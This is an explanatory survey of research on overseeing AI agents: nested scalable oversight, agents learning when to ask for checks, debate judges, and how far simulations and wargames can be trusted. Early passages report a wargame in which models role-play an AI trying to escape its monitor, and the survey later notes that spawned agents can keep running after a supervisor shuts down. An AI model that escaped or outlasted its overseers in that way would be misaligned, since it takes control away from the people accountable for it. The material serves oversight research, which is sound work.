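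In the wargame, the AI and its monitor submit plans in each of five simulated months. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns the plans into a story and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. More capable models were hardly better at escaping, and this changed little under stricter rules. The 9.4% must therefore reflect the game's difficulty for the monitor more than the AI's strength.

One reason may be that playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from actually escaping, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. They had to tell the models to act as adversaries, and a model that describes a plan well might be unable to carry it out. The narrator may also have given better plans too little credit ("How outcomes are scored, and by whom" covers models as judges). It also reused details, and the same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

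The slopes are more useful than the percentages. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from general ability than its opponent does. Debate comes closest to meeting the second condition, because the judges improved with general ability and the debaters didn't.

### Chains of overseers

If a Guard is too weak to oversee a system directly, it might oversee one of intermediate strength, which then oversees the stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Suppose the first Guard has a general rating of 1000 and the final system 1400. In a two-step chain, the Guard oversees a system rated 1200. If it succeeds, that system becomes the trusted Guard for the one rated 1400. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances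 for each step.

When both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, the formula is

chance of success = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))^(−n)

Here n is the number of steps, G is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final system, and D is how much more skilled the final system is at the game. The term D − G is the Houdini's lead over a Guard of the same general ability, and G/n is its extra lead from being one step more capable than its Guard. The table uses G = 400.

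| Steps | Equal skill (D = 0): each step | Equal skill: whole chain | System 400 points more skilled (D = 400): each step | 400 points more skilled: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 57.7% | 24% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 1.7% |

A Guard would have a 400-point lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. With a single step of oversight, the AI system's greater ability cancels that lead. With two steps, the Guard has a 200-point lead in each, and the better odds outweigh the need to win twice. With four, the odds per step improve only a little more, not enough to make up for the two extra steps the Guards must win.

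If the final system is 400 points more skilled, a Guard has no lead over an equally capable opponent, so it is the weaker player at every step, however small. Adding steps only adds contests it will probably lose. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when D equals G. When the game overwhelmingly favors Guards, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 for every 400 points of general gap.

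Strangely, the formula also gives a best chain of five steps, with an 88% success rate, when the general gap doubles to 800 while skill stays equal. The final system is now far more capable in general but no better at this game, so the systems below it are easy to oversee. A developer therefore can't tell from general ability alone whether a chain will work.

The numbers depend on treating the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors. In the two-step chain, where each step succeeds 76% of the time, the overall rate could be as high as 76% if both steps always succeed or fail together, or as low as 52% if they never fail together. At 52%, the chain has almost no advantage over one with a single step.

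A larger problem is that the games leave out what happens after the Guard succeeds. A Guard that finds a backdoor has learned that the system is untrustworthy, but the chain then requires that system to become a trustworthy Guard. That would take a further step, such as retraining, so the detection rate alone doesn't measure whether the whole process succeeds.

The chance of failure also grows as the process is repeated. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life as the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to 50%, assuming any failure is permanent. A process that works 90% of the time has a half-life of about 6.6 repetitions. They suggest that researchers could one day use more realistic games to estimate the risk of losing control of powerful AI, but these four games are much too simple for that.

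### When the agent decides whether to ask

Engels and colleagues assume that the overseer and the AI have opposite goals. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) instead study a trained agent that can learn to cooperate. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to carry it out or ask for oversight. At the same time, a person chooses whether to trust the agent or check it.

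| | The person trusts | The person checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The top right cell is unusual because the person can't stop an agent that acts without asking, even by choosing to check. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent agents that are too fast or too costly to interrupt. Safety then depends entirely on whether the agent asks. Their model extends the Off-Switch Game, an earlier model of a one-time decision in which a machine chooses whether to let a person turn it off.

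Their main theorem gives two conditions under which more autonomy for the agent can't harm the person. First, the game must be a "Markov potential game", meaning that whenever one player changes strategy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a single score shared by both players. Each player's expected reward is then the shared score plus a private part that only the other player's strategy affects. Second, the person's private part must not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, so the person gets no separate benefit from being asked.

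Suppose the agent gains 3 points by acting on its own. The shared score must also rise by 3, because the agent can't change the private part of its score. If avoiding an interruption is worth 1 point to the person, the person gains 4. But if being asked was worth 5 points to the person, the private part of the person's score falls by 5 and the person loses 2 overall, so the guarantee fails.

That second condition may often fail in practice. Answering questions keeps a reviewer's skills from fading, and a person accountable for the agent's work may want to see it for that reason alone.

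The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and checking. The theorem is then almost true by definition, because whatever helps one player helps the other equally. The hard part is making sure the agent pursues this reward and the list of unsafe actions is complete.

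The paper also proves a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose no more than 4κ / (1 − γ) when the agent gains by acting alone. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.5, the limit is 200 points. One safety violation costs 50 points in the paper's simulation, so the guarantee would allow a loss equal to four violations.

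### Lava and smart locks

The first simulation uses a 10-by-12 grid. The agent learns an efficient route to a goal, then the researchers put lava across that route in three places without retraining the agent. Two small programs learn when the agent should ask and when a simulated human should check. The simulated human recognizes danger but doesn't know the way to the goal, so it replaces a dangerous move with a random safe one.

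At first, about 15% of test runs ended in a violation. After 2,500 rounds of training, none did, and the agent asked for help on 28% of steps, down from about half. When Overman and Bayati gave the two players different costs, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the human checked on about 32%, and there were still no violations. This version had the 200-point limit, so the players did much better than the theorem guarantees.

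The second simulation has 144 office and household tasks, with 30 held back for testing. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 PM but sets no end time. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human. At risky steps, the agent asked the human 99% of the time, and the human almost always checked. At safe steps, each did so less than 4% of the time.

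Before training, the copies already asked or checked at about 85% of the risky steps and 40% to 50% of the safe ones, so much of what they learned was to stop interrupting when nothing was wrong. This saves attention, but the simulation applies the same penalty to every question, even though a question is a greater burden when other requests are waiting ("How many AI agents can one person supervise").

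Two features of the tasks made success easier. The description of the smart-lock step includes the fact that the user gave no end time, so neither model had to notice the omission. When the agent asked and the human checked, the program always prevented the violation. The results therefore show that two models can learn when to check, but not that a reviewer would find the mistake. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for later work.

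### Does a more capable model make a better overseer?

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) suggests that general ability is an imperfect guide to skill at oversight. Xu asked nine language models to check whether an assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. In the most obvious cases, the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as an address. A 20-line program found all of these, while the models averaged 60.9%, where chance was 50%.

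The more capable models did not clearly perform better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between capability and performance. Telling the models what to look for closed 61% of the shortfall. A Guard's rating in the Elo model may therefore reflect its instructions as much as its ability, and better instructions could be a cheaper way to improve a Guard than using a stronger model.

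In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve programming and logic problems, another copy of it criticize the answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with debate than when it heard only the first model defend its answer. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This explanation for when debate helps is tentative, since the study tested only five pairings. The judge's general ability didn't predict whether debate would help. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so long debates may not be worth running.

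*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines statistical calibration with methods for making agents cautious, to provide formal guarantees while an agent carries out a sequence of actions. It describes this approach as complementary to the work on capability gaps.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on using language models as overseers. The study tested people and models as judges on little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A separate group of people who heard from only one AI adviser did not improve.

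The results for model judges were mixed. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about the topic, debate made almost no difference to its overall accuracy.

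The human result is encouraging for debate, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, too small to rule out a true accuracy of 50% after the debate. Carro and colleagues also found that combining several people's judgments in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, but the same method did not significantly improve models' accuracy. If the first overseer in a chain is a person or a panel, its success rate has to be measured in tests with people.

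## When a simulated comparison is valid

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A simulation can fall short in two ways. The program may not do what its designers intended, which is a failure of verification. Or it may work as intended but not resemble the world closely enough for the question, for example because its simulated reviewer never gets tired, which is a failure of validation.

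Verification usually has a definite answer. A modeller can give the program a case with a known result, such as the reviewer with twelve agents, whose average response time should be 10 minutes. The modeller can also run one arrangement under two names. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the program has a bug. Bugs do the most damage in the parts of the program where the arrangements differ. If the program counts a veto as successful even when it arrives after the weapon has fired, every run will favor the veto. The arithmetic done on the results needs checking too, as the mismatched averages in the CSIS staff scores show.

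Moffat (2011), in *Adapting Modeling & Simulation for Network Enabled Operations*, describes the simulations that British defence analysts use and treats each one as a scientific theory, which evidence can refute but can't prove. A model is therefore valid only in the sense that it has survived its tests so far, for the kind of use those tests covered. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, says that games about combat near Taiwan can reveal military problems, but warns against reusing them to study deterrence or how to end a war, because political questions need different information. Similarly, a simulator that predicts queues well may not help predict how many errors the reviewers catch.

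Human behavior in a simulation is also harder to validate than machine behavior. Analysts can compare a simulated gun's rate of fire with a real gun's. A wargame's data come from people making decisions in an artificial setting, so a wargame can't validate its own results and needs other analysis alongside it, as War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* points out.

### Four kinds of validity

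A comparison has internal validity if the arrangement caused the difference in results. *Serious Games as a Validation Tool for PREDIS*, which tests a decision aid for disaster managers, lists common threats to internal validity, including outside events between two tests and participants getting hungry during the session. The designers kept sessions to between 45 and 90 minutes for that reason. Fatigue is a special problem in oversight trials because some arrangements are more tiring than others. If everyone spends an hour approving each action and then an hour monitoring, the monitoring results come from people already tired from approving actions.

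Construct validity means that a setting or measure captures the thing it is named after. POWer, for example, represents autonomy mostly through a skill setting, so its results about autonomy are largely results about skill. In oversight studies, review is the construct most likely to be captured poorly. A log may contain 300 approvals by a reviewer who read none of the proposals. Few vetoes may mean either that the AI was good or that the operator was passive.

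Statistical validity depends on having enough independent observations of the right kind. Suppose 2% of an AI agent's decisions are wrong. A reviewer who checks 1,000 decisions will meet about 20 errors. If she catches 16, her observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The other 980 decisions tell us nothing about how often she catches errors. Nor would 10,000 simulated runs narrow the interval, since they would all assume the figure in question. (The 90 CSIS scores per design had a similar weakness, because they came from only three language models.)

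External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the simulation. Experimenters plant more errors than real work contains because they need enough to measure. A reviewer who sees an error every ten minutes has a reason to stay alert that one who sees an error every month may lack. Frequent errors probably inflate the measured performance of monitoring more than that of approval, since monitoring doesn't force the operator to look at each case. The dispute over why language models escalate is also partly about external validity, because few studies have tested whether people would escalate under the same rules. Koehler, Bricio-Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Applying complex adaptive systems research results to combat simulations of the generation-after-next*, argue that combat models still assume a tightly constrained form of command and control within each service. Such models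 may be unable to represent a new arrangement.

### Wrong numbers, right ranking

Modellers often admit that their absolute figures are rough but hope that the ranking is right. The ranking will be right if the errors affect every arrangement equally, for example if the model omits a cost of five units per decision that applies to all of them.

Errors in models of oversight often affect some arrangements more than others, because arrangements rely on human attention to different degrees. Someone who must approve each action has to judge every one well, while someone who sets limits in advance needs good judgement at the start and much less during the operation. A model that overestimates attention therefore biases the comparison toward the arrangement that relies on it most.

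Take an invented example. Approval before action costs 0.8 units of delay per decision and catches 80% of errors. Monitoring costs no delay and catches 30%. Each uncaught error costs 100 units. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, the average cost per decision is

approval: 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 × p

monitoring: 100 × 0.7 × p

The two are equal when p is 1.6%, and approval is better above that. If reviewers actually catch only 50% of errors, perhaps because they approve most proposals at a glance, the cost of approval becomes 0.8 + 50p and the threshold rises to 4%.

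| Decisions that are wrong | Monitoring | Approval, 80% caught | Approval, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

This assumption reverses the ranking at an error rate of 2% or 3%, but at 1% or 5% it changes the totals without changing which option ranks first. Whether a doubtful assumption matters therefore depends on the real operation's error rate.

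The general formula for the threshold is

threshold = cost of delay / (cost of an uncaught error × difference between the catch rates)

The catch rates affect the threshold only through their difference, so the threshold stays at 1.6% if both rates are ten percentage points too high. If both are too high by the same proportion, the true difference is smaller and the threshold is higher. For example, it is about 2.6% if the true rates are 50% and 18.75%. A wrong value for a setting that the arrangements share can also change the ranking. If an uncaught error actually costs 50 units instead of 100, the threshold doubles to 3.2%, because monitoring lets more errors through and so benefits more from the lower cost.

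### Testing how firm a ranking is

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The most useful version here is finding the break-even point. If 2% of decisions are wrong, approval beats monitoring as long as reviewers catch more than 70% of errors. If 3% are wrong, they need to catch only 57%. The confidence interval for the reviewer who caught 16 out of 20 errors includes 70%, so at a 2% error rate her employer needs to measure her catch rate more precisely before choosing an arrangement. At 3%, the evidence narrowly favors approval, because the interval starts at about 58%. Analysts should also change several settings together, since a lower catch rate may change the conclusion only at some error rates.

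Shared random seeds remove some of the luck from a comparison. A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Suppose each arrangement handles 1,000 decisions at an error rate of 2%, and reviewers catch exactly their expected share. With different seeds, the approval run might contain 23 errors and the monitoring run 17. Approval then costs 1,260 units and monitoring 1,190, so monitoring appears better even though it is worse. When both face the same errors, approval costs less, at 1,260 units against 1,610 with 23 errors and 1,140 against 1,190 with 17.

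For shared seeds to work, the program has to keep the random sequences in step. If approval uses an extra random draw for each review, the next decision may be an error under one arrangement but not under the other. The usual solution is a separate sequence for each source of chance, such as arrivals, AI errors and review times. Shared seeds don't correct false assumptions, so if the catch rate is wrong, it will be wrong in every pair of runs.

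Equal resources matter in this example because the delay of 0.8 units depends on the number of reviewers. If extra staff cut the delay to 0.4 units, the threshold for approval drops to 0.8%.

A comparison also needs baselines, simple alternatives that any serious arrangement ought to beat. One is no oversight, where a 3% error rate causes an average loss of 3 units per decision. Both arrangements do better than this, even if approval catches only half of the errors. An automatic check is another good baseline, since a 20-line program outperformed nine language models at spotting the most obvious data leaks in Xu's study.

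Preregistration guards against adjusting a simulation's settings until the favored arrangement wins, which an analyst can do without intending to cheat. A simulation may have dozens of settings. If an analyst compares two equally good arrangements under 20 independent sets of conditions, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the usual 5% level. To preregister a study, the analyst publishes the arrangements, the range of settings, the outcome measure and the planned analysis before the first run. The analyst can still test new ideas afterward, but readers can see that they weren't part of the original plan.

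Finally, another team can rebuild the comparison in a second simulator. If the second simulator produces the same ranking, the ranking probably didn't come from a bug or quirk in the first. But the two simulators have to be independent. Moffat describes how analysts adjust the land battle in one British campaign model, COMAND, to fit a more detailed one, CLARION. If both models gave the same result for a land battle, that would be weak evidence that either was right.

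A simulation cannot establish how attentive people really are. Modellers need outside evidence for that, either from history or from experiments.

### Refighting the Falklands War

Moffat describes two levels of validation for the British models. At the first, military experts judge whether the model behaves sensibly given its inputs. At the second, the model has to reproduce historical conflicts. The main test case was the 1982 Falklands War.

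COMAND simulates a whole campaign at sea and in the air. Each side starts with a plan of missions, which can branch after an important event, such as the loss of a major warship. Local commanders also react to what their sensors show them. For example, a British ship heading to a patrol area may attack a target it comes across if the attack is likely to succeed. The analysts ran the war 160 times and compared the spread of results with the historical record.

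In reality, Britain lost nine ships, counting three that were too badly damaged to fight on. COMAND produced a similar total at roughly the right times, though some losses came slightly early. Moffat attributes the early losses to the rules of engagement, which had to change everywhere at once in the model, so fighting at South Georgia also started the fighting around the Falklands. Argentine ship losses matched closely too, but the model included only two of Argentina's seven lost ships. The analysts left out 36 of the 70 Argentine aircraft losses because the model didn't represent those aircraft types or causes of loss. It predicted slightly more than the remaining 34.

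The model also produced events that never happened. In some runs the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano survived, a planned pincer attack went ahead, and British losses were heavy. In the model, the chance of losing a British ship to a submarine's torpedo was about 70%, although no submarine hit one in the real war. These outcomes don't refute the model, because the war happened only once, and Moffat acknowledges that nobody knows whether its course was typical.

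The largest qualification is that the analysts had set the effectiveness of each engagement to the level achieved in the war. Moffat argues that this makes the comparison a fair test of the command model. Total losses depend on the number of engagements and the effectiveness of each, so with effectiveness fixed, a good match suggests that the simulated commanders got into about the right number of fights. The argument is sound, but nobody could have made this adjustment before the war. The match is therefore evidence about how the model represents command, not about its ability to forecast losses.

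The second test used SIMBAT, a model of land combat, to refight the battle of Goose Green. The analysts drew on interviews with people who had fought in the campaign to define strong, medium and weak forces, which differed in fatigue, shock, surprise and the share of soldiers who took part in the fighting. They ran each of the nine pairings 30 times. A medium British force against a weak Argentine one came closest to the real battle, with average losses of 12 British and 52 Argentine. In the real battle, 18 British and 55 Argentines were killed.

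Moffat says one would expect this pairing, since the British were well trained but tired and the Argentine soldiers were conscripts with barely four months' training. But the result depends heavily on that choice. If the Argentine force is rated medium instead of weak, British losses rise from 12 to 79 and Argentine losses fall to 16. An analyst who overestimated the conscripts' morale before the battle would have predicted far heavier losses for the British than for the Argentines.

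The timing of the battle was another test. It began at midnight.

| Event | Real battle | SIMBAT, medium British against weak Argentine |
|---|---|---|
| Burntside House and hill secured | 04:00 | 03:00 |
| British companies reach Coronation Point and pass the northern positions | 06:30 | 04:30 |
| Companies held up at Darwin Ridge and Middle Hill | 07:30 | 06:15 |
| Darwin Ridge and Boca House taken | 10:30 | 11:15 |
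| Companies at their final positions | 17:00 | 19:15 |

Moffat reports that the model's finishing time was 1.13 times the real one. The errors at intermediate stages were larger. In the model, the British passed the northern positions two hours early, then took five hours instead of three to get from being held up to capturing the ridge. Still, earlier simulations of this kind of battle had always run much too fast, and Moffat credits the improvement to the representation of command, fatigue and shock.

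A simulation's match with history doesn't show that each of its assumptions was right, as an article in Small Wars Journal notes. The article suggests a harder test: run the simulation before a battle and compare its prediction with the outcome. There are few historical cases of human-AI arrangements to reproduce, so simulations of them have to be tested mostly through experiments.

### An Air Force model and its players

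Goodman (2016) alternated between simulation and experiment in a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*. The task was a tablet game called Space Navigator, in which a spaceship appears every two seconds and the player draws a route to the planet of the same color. Ships earn points for arriving and for passing over bonuses, and lose points in collisions and no-fly zones. When a ship has gone without a route for a set time, a software agent draws a straight line to the right planet. The agent ignores obstacles, but the player can redraw its routes.

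An earlier experiment used a two-second delay. The average number of first routes that players drew in a five-minute game fell from 126 without the agent to 23 with it, while the number they redrew rose from 22 to 44. The average score rose by 39%. People had mostly switched from doing the task to supervising the agent, whereas Goodman had expected them to keep drawing routes and leave ships to the agent only when they couldn't keep up. A model built on that expectation would have overestimated how many first routes people drew.

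Goodman therefore built a model in IMPRINT, a discrete-event simulator of human workload, with a rule for how likely a player is to leave a ship to the agent. The model reproduced the results of the earlier experiment well, with an average score of 8,053 against the players' 8,043. This match was weak evidence for the model, because much of the model came from the same data. The model's results also varied far less than the players' did, with a standard deviation of about 3 for the agent's routes per game, compared with 24 in the experiment.

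The main test was to predict what would happen at other delays. Goodman had no data on how players would adapt to a slower agent, so he assumed that their reliance on it would fall linearly as the delay grew. To see how much the slope mattered, he also tried slopes 10% steeper and 10% shallower. The average score changed by no more than 24 points, but at a delay of 8.6 seconds the number of routes that players drew changed by eight to ten. He ran the simulation 100 times at each delay, using the same random seeds.

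Twenty new participants then played with delays of 0.1, 2.6, 5.6, 8.6 and 11.6 seconds, in an order that varied between people. The table shows how well the model's averages predicted the participants' averages across the five delays. A perfect prediction would give 1 in both columns.

| Measure | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 0.99 | 1.049 |
| First routes drawn by the agent | 0.985 | 0.917 |
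| Redrawn routes | 0.747 | 0.89 |
| Score | 0.777 | 0.86 |

The predictions of who would draw the routes were very accurate, though the results at the shortest and longest delays were fairly easy to predict. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, no player could draw a route before the agent did, and with 11.6 seconds, players had plenty of time to draw the routes themselves.

The model predicted too high a score at every delay, but its scores followed the same general pattern as the experiment's, dropping as the agent got slower and then leveling off. Goodman suspects that the people whose results went into the model were better players than those in the experiment. An error like that raises all the predicted scores without changing their ranking.

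A designer who needed more than the ranking might still have wrongly concluded from the model that a 5.6-second delay was harmless. The model showed no significant difference in score between delays of 2.6 and 5.6 seconds, and its largest drop, 10%, came between 5.6 and 8.6 seconds. In the experiment, scores fell by about 247 points for each second of delay up to 8.6 seconds, so going from 2.6 to 5.6 seconds would have lowered the score by about 740 points.

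The averages also combine two kinds of player. At 2.6 seconds, the agent drew 128 of the 150 first routes on average. But a few participants, three or four of the 20 judging by these averages, disliked the agent and drew about half of the routes themselves. For everyone else, the agent drew 139. The model predicted the group well without representing either kind of player. That is enough for estimating a typical score, but not for finding out whether one stubborn or passive supervisor would cause an accident.

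The thesis also illustrates two of the threats to validity. Participants drew 10 to 15 more first routes per game in the first two blocks than in the last three. The trend was not statistically significant, but if everyone had played the delays in the same order, it could have looked like an effect of the delay. The workload measures raise a question of construct validity. IMPRINT adds up the visual, auditory, cognitive and physical demands of each task, while the players rated their own workload on a questionnaire. Goodman couldn't compare the two measures directly, so he asked an expert to judge the model's workload values.

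Space Navigator is a game, and most of its players weren't military operators supervising weapons. But the test is methodologically stronger than the Falklands comparison because the model made its predictions before the new players started.

### Can a wargame be an experiment?

Experiments like Goodman's are small and tightly controlled. Wargames involve richer decisions, and their designers disagree about whether they can test anything. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) thinks that wargames can produce both valid knowledge and "valid-looking garbage", and that users need principles for telling the two apart.

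Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, want those principles to come from experimental science. Most wargames are played once, so there is nothing to compare the outcome with. They argue that to learn whether decision-support algorithms in nuclear command make escalation more likely, researchers must run the game many times with and without the algorithms and assign players at random, and that other teams should be able to repeat the study. They also worry that the "white cell", the staff who decide what happens between moves, could steer a game toward the result a sponsor wants. In their own game, SIGNAL, they varied which weapons the players had and found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. They published the rules so that others could check or change them.

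Ed McGrady, who spent decades building wargames, takes the opposite view in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* (2019). He sees wargames as messy, unrepeatable events that are valuable because real people bring ambition, fear and misunderstanding to them. They can reveal that an enemy may attack your supplies, but not how many tons a port must unload each day. He fears that efforts to make games more scientific will remove what they do best. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) argues that a wargame can't prove a theory, because it involves too many variables and nobody can be confident that the results apply to reality. Designing one is still useful, since it forces a theorist to decide exactly what counts as a threat and how quickly people react to it.

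Another objection is that players may not resemble real decision-makers. After Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues promoted large-scale games in *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science*, Jenny Oberholtzer and colleagues answered in the same journal that unrepresentative players can produce statistically significant results that are irrelevant to policy. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen defend the experimental approach in a chapter of *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022), arguing that it isn't clear that elites decide better than the public, or even differently, and that elites are often overconfident. They accept that secrecy is a problem, because outside researchers can't review or repeat a classified game.

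The objection about players is probably weaker for oversight than for nuclear crises, because researchers can recruit people who do the job being simulated. Very few people have advised a president, but thousands review loans, direct aircraft or supervise software agents.

Banks takes a middle position in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*. He agrees that most wargames can't meet the standards of a controlled test, but points out that science also includes explaining a single case in detail and discovering the mechanisms that link causes to effects. By that standard, RAND's game about autonomous weapons was useful because it revealed a mechanism, the use of autonomy settings as signals.

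The two camps disagree less than they seem to. McGrady makes an exception for games "specifically, and painstakingly" designed as experiments, and Goldblum and Reddie accept one-off games for teaching and exploration. The CSIS crisis game, which used random assignment and a scripted opponent, shows that experiments of this kind are possible. The camps still dispute how much realism such experiments lose. Goldblum and Reddie admit that controls can restrict players' freedom, but this need not be a serious loss in an oversight study, because the decision of interest is often only whether to accept, change or stop what the machine proposes.

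Sample size is the harder problem. Valeriano and Jensen suggest that a sample of about 1,000 will generally produce statistical significance, depending on how many versions of the game there are. The required sample depends more on the size of the effect. Suppose each team faces one planted error, and 80% of teams catch it under one arrangement but 50% under the other. A researcher needs about 39 teams per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rates are 80% and 75%, the number rises to about 1,100 per arrangement. Planting ten errors in each game would reduce the number of teams needed, though not by a factor of ten, because a team that misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

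## From simulation results to the design of decision systems

Anyone who builds a decision system must decide how many reviewers it needs, which actions require approval, when it must slow down or stop, and who takes over if communications fail. Simulation can inform all of these choices, because a modeller can change each one and measure the effect. Simulation alone can't determine who is accountable, what the law requires, or which harms are acceptable.

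### Choices a simulation can and can't settle

The number of reviewers needed depends on how long requests can wait. In the queue example with two-minute reviews, one reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour if answers must arrive within six minutes on average, or 24 if ten minutes is acceptable.

Rules that slow or stop an agent limit the harm a fault can do before someone intervenes. If a faulty agent sends one wrong payment a minute and a person takes 15 minutes to stop it, 15 wrong payments go out. A limit of one payment every five minutes cuts that to three, but it delays correct payments. A simulation can estimate both effects for a range of limits.

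Modellers need to simulate communication failures to decide who should take over when they happen. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, recommends injecting faults such as unavailable agents, late responses and contradictory results from tools, then measuring whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. It also explains that when a supervising agent shuts down, the agents it started may keep running, a failure that a test of one agent would miss. The remedies are to pass the shutdown signal to every agent and to give each one a time limit. A simulation of a lost link should therefore check which agents are still running as well as who is in charge.

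Simulation can inform decisions about accountability but can't settle them. A simulation may show that the employee who answers for an AI agent's work would have 96 seconds to check each decision. That is a good argument against blaming her for every error, but it doesn't determine whether the responsibility belongs to her manager, the company or the software's supplier. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing an agent like an apprentice, whose record builds up over time, but point out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable for its actions. A good record may justify giving the agent more work, but someone else must still answer for that work.

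Deciding how much harm is acceptable also requires a value judgement. A modeller who assigns a harm weight of 5 to a wrongly frozen account and 100 to a wrongly sold debt has judged the second error to be 20 times as bad for borrowers. The simulation can only show how much the ranking depends on that judgement.

### Controls for overloaded reviewers

Reid and colleagues call the main danger "oversight saturation", where agents produce more work than people can check and reviewers start approving by reflex, often long before any serious error gets through. The framework lists several controls.

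A reviewer capacity threshold is the largest load one reviewer can sustain in a given period, set separately for each level of risk. The organization tracks the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, and how often reviewers escalate a case, override the agent or catch a planted error. If the load exceeds the threshold, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. The framework doesn't specify numerical thresholds, so each organization has to determine its own. A queueing model can give a first estimate of the load, but the organization also has to measure what share of planted errors reviewers catch at that load.

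Routing actions by risk reduces the load on human reviewers. Automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review any that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. A programmer can list the actions that can't be undone, but novelty and confidence may depend on the agent's own assessment, and an agent that misunderstands a case may also be confident about it.

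The Pentagon already uses a rule of this kind for its own software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on September 8, 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Development teams remain fully accountable for the code. All other AI-generated code must still go through much the same review and security testing as code that people write, which limits how much work the rule saves.

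Planted errors test whether reviewers notice faults. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting synthetic failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the approval stream. For a replayed case, experts first work out the right answer without time pressure, and the organization then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal load. If experts find faults in 20 old cases and reviewers catch 11, the nine misses give a rough measure of what the system lets through, although it leaves out errors the experts also missed. The software has to intercept any planted item that reviewers approve, or the test will cause the harm it is meant to detect.

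Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. Organizations can reserve some decisions for people to keep them engaged and in practice, which would counter the decline in skills described in the workforce simulation.

### What designers should expect of reviewers

Reviewers may not work the way a procedure assumes. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents live. They mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly, then reviewed the results. When developers did step in during a task, the agent sometimes didn't get back on track, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. For such users, a reliable stop button may be more useful than a way to correct an agent in mid-task.

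The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The last habit is the most worrying because it weakens the check where the person is least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed, although agents trained on similar material may make the same error.

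The developers already adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes informally. One participant approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. A designer can build on that habit, but should plant errors that the developers' shortcuts would miss, such as a change that passes every test but departs from the plan.

Corrections create work that a simple queue model would leave out. Developers told the interviewers that they had to review the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. If a fifth of all reviews end in a correction that needs another full review, the load on the reviewer with twelve agents rises from 24 reviews an hour to 30, which is exactly the reviewer's capacity, and the queue grows without limit.

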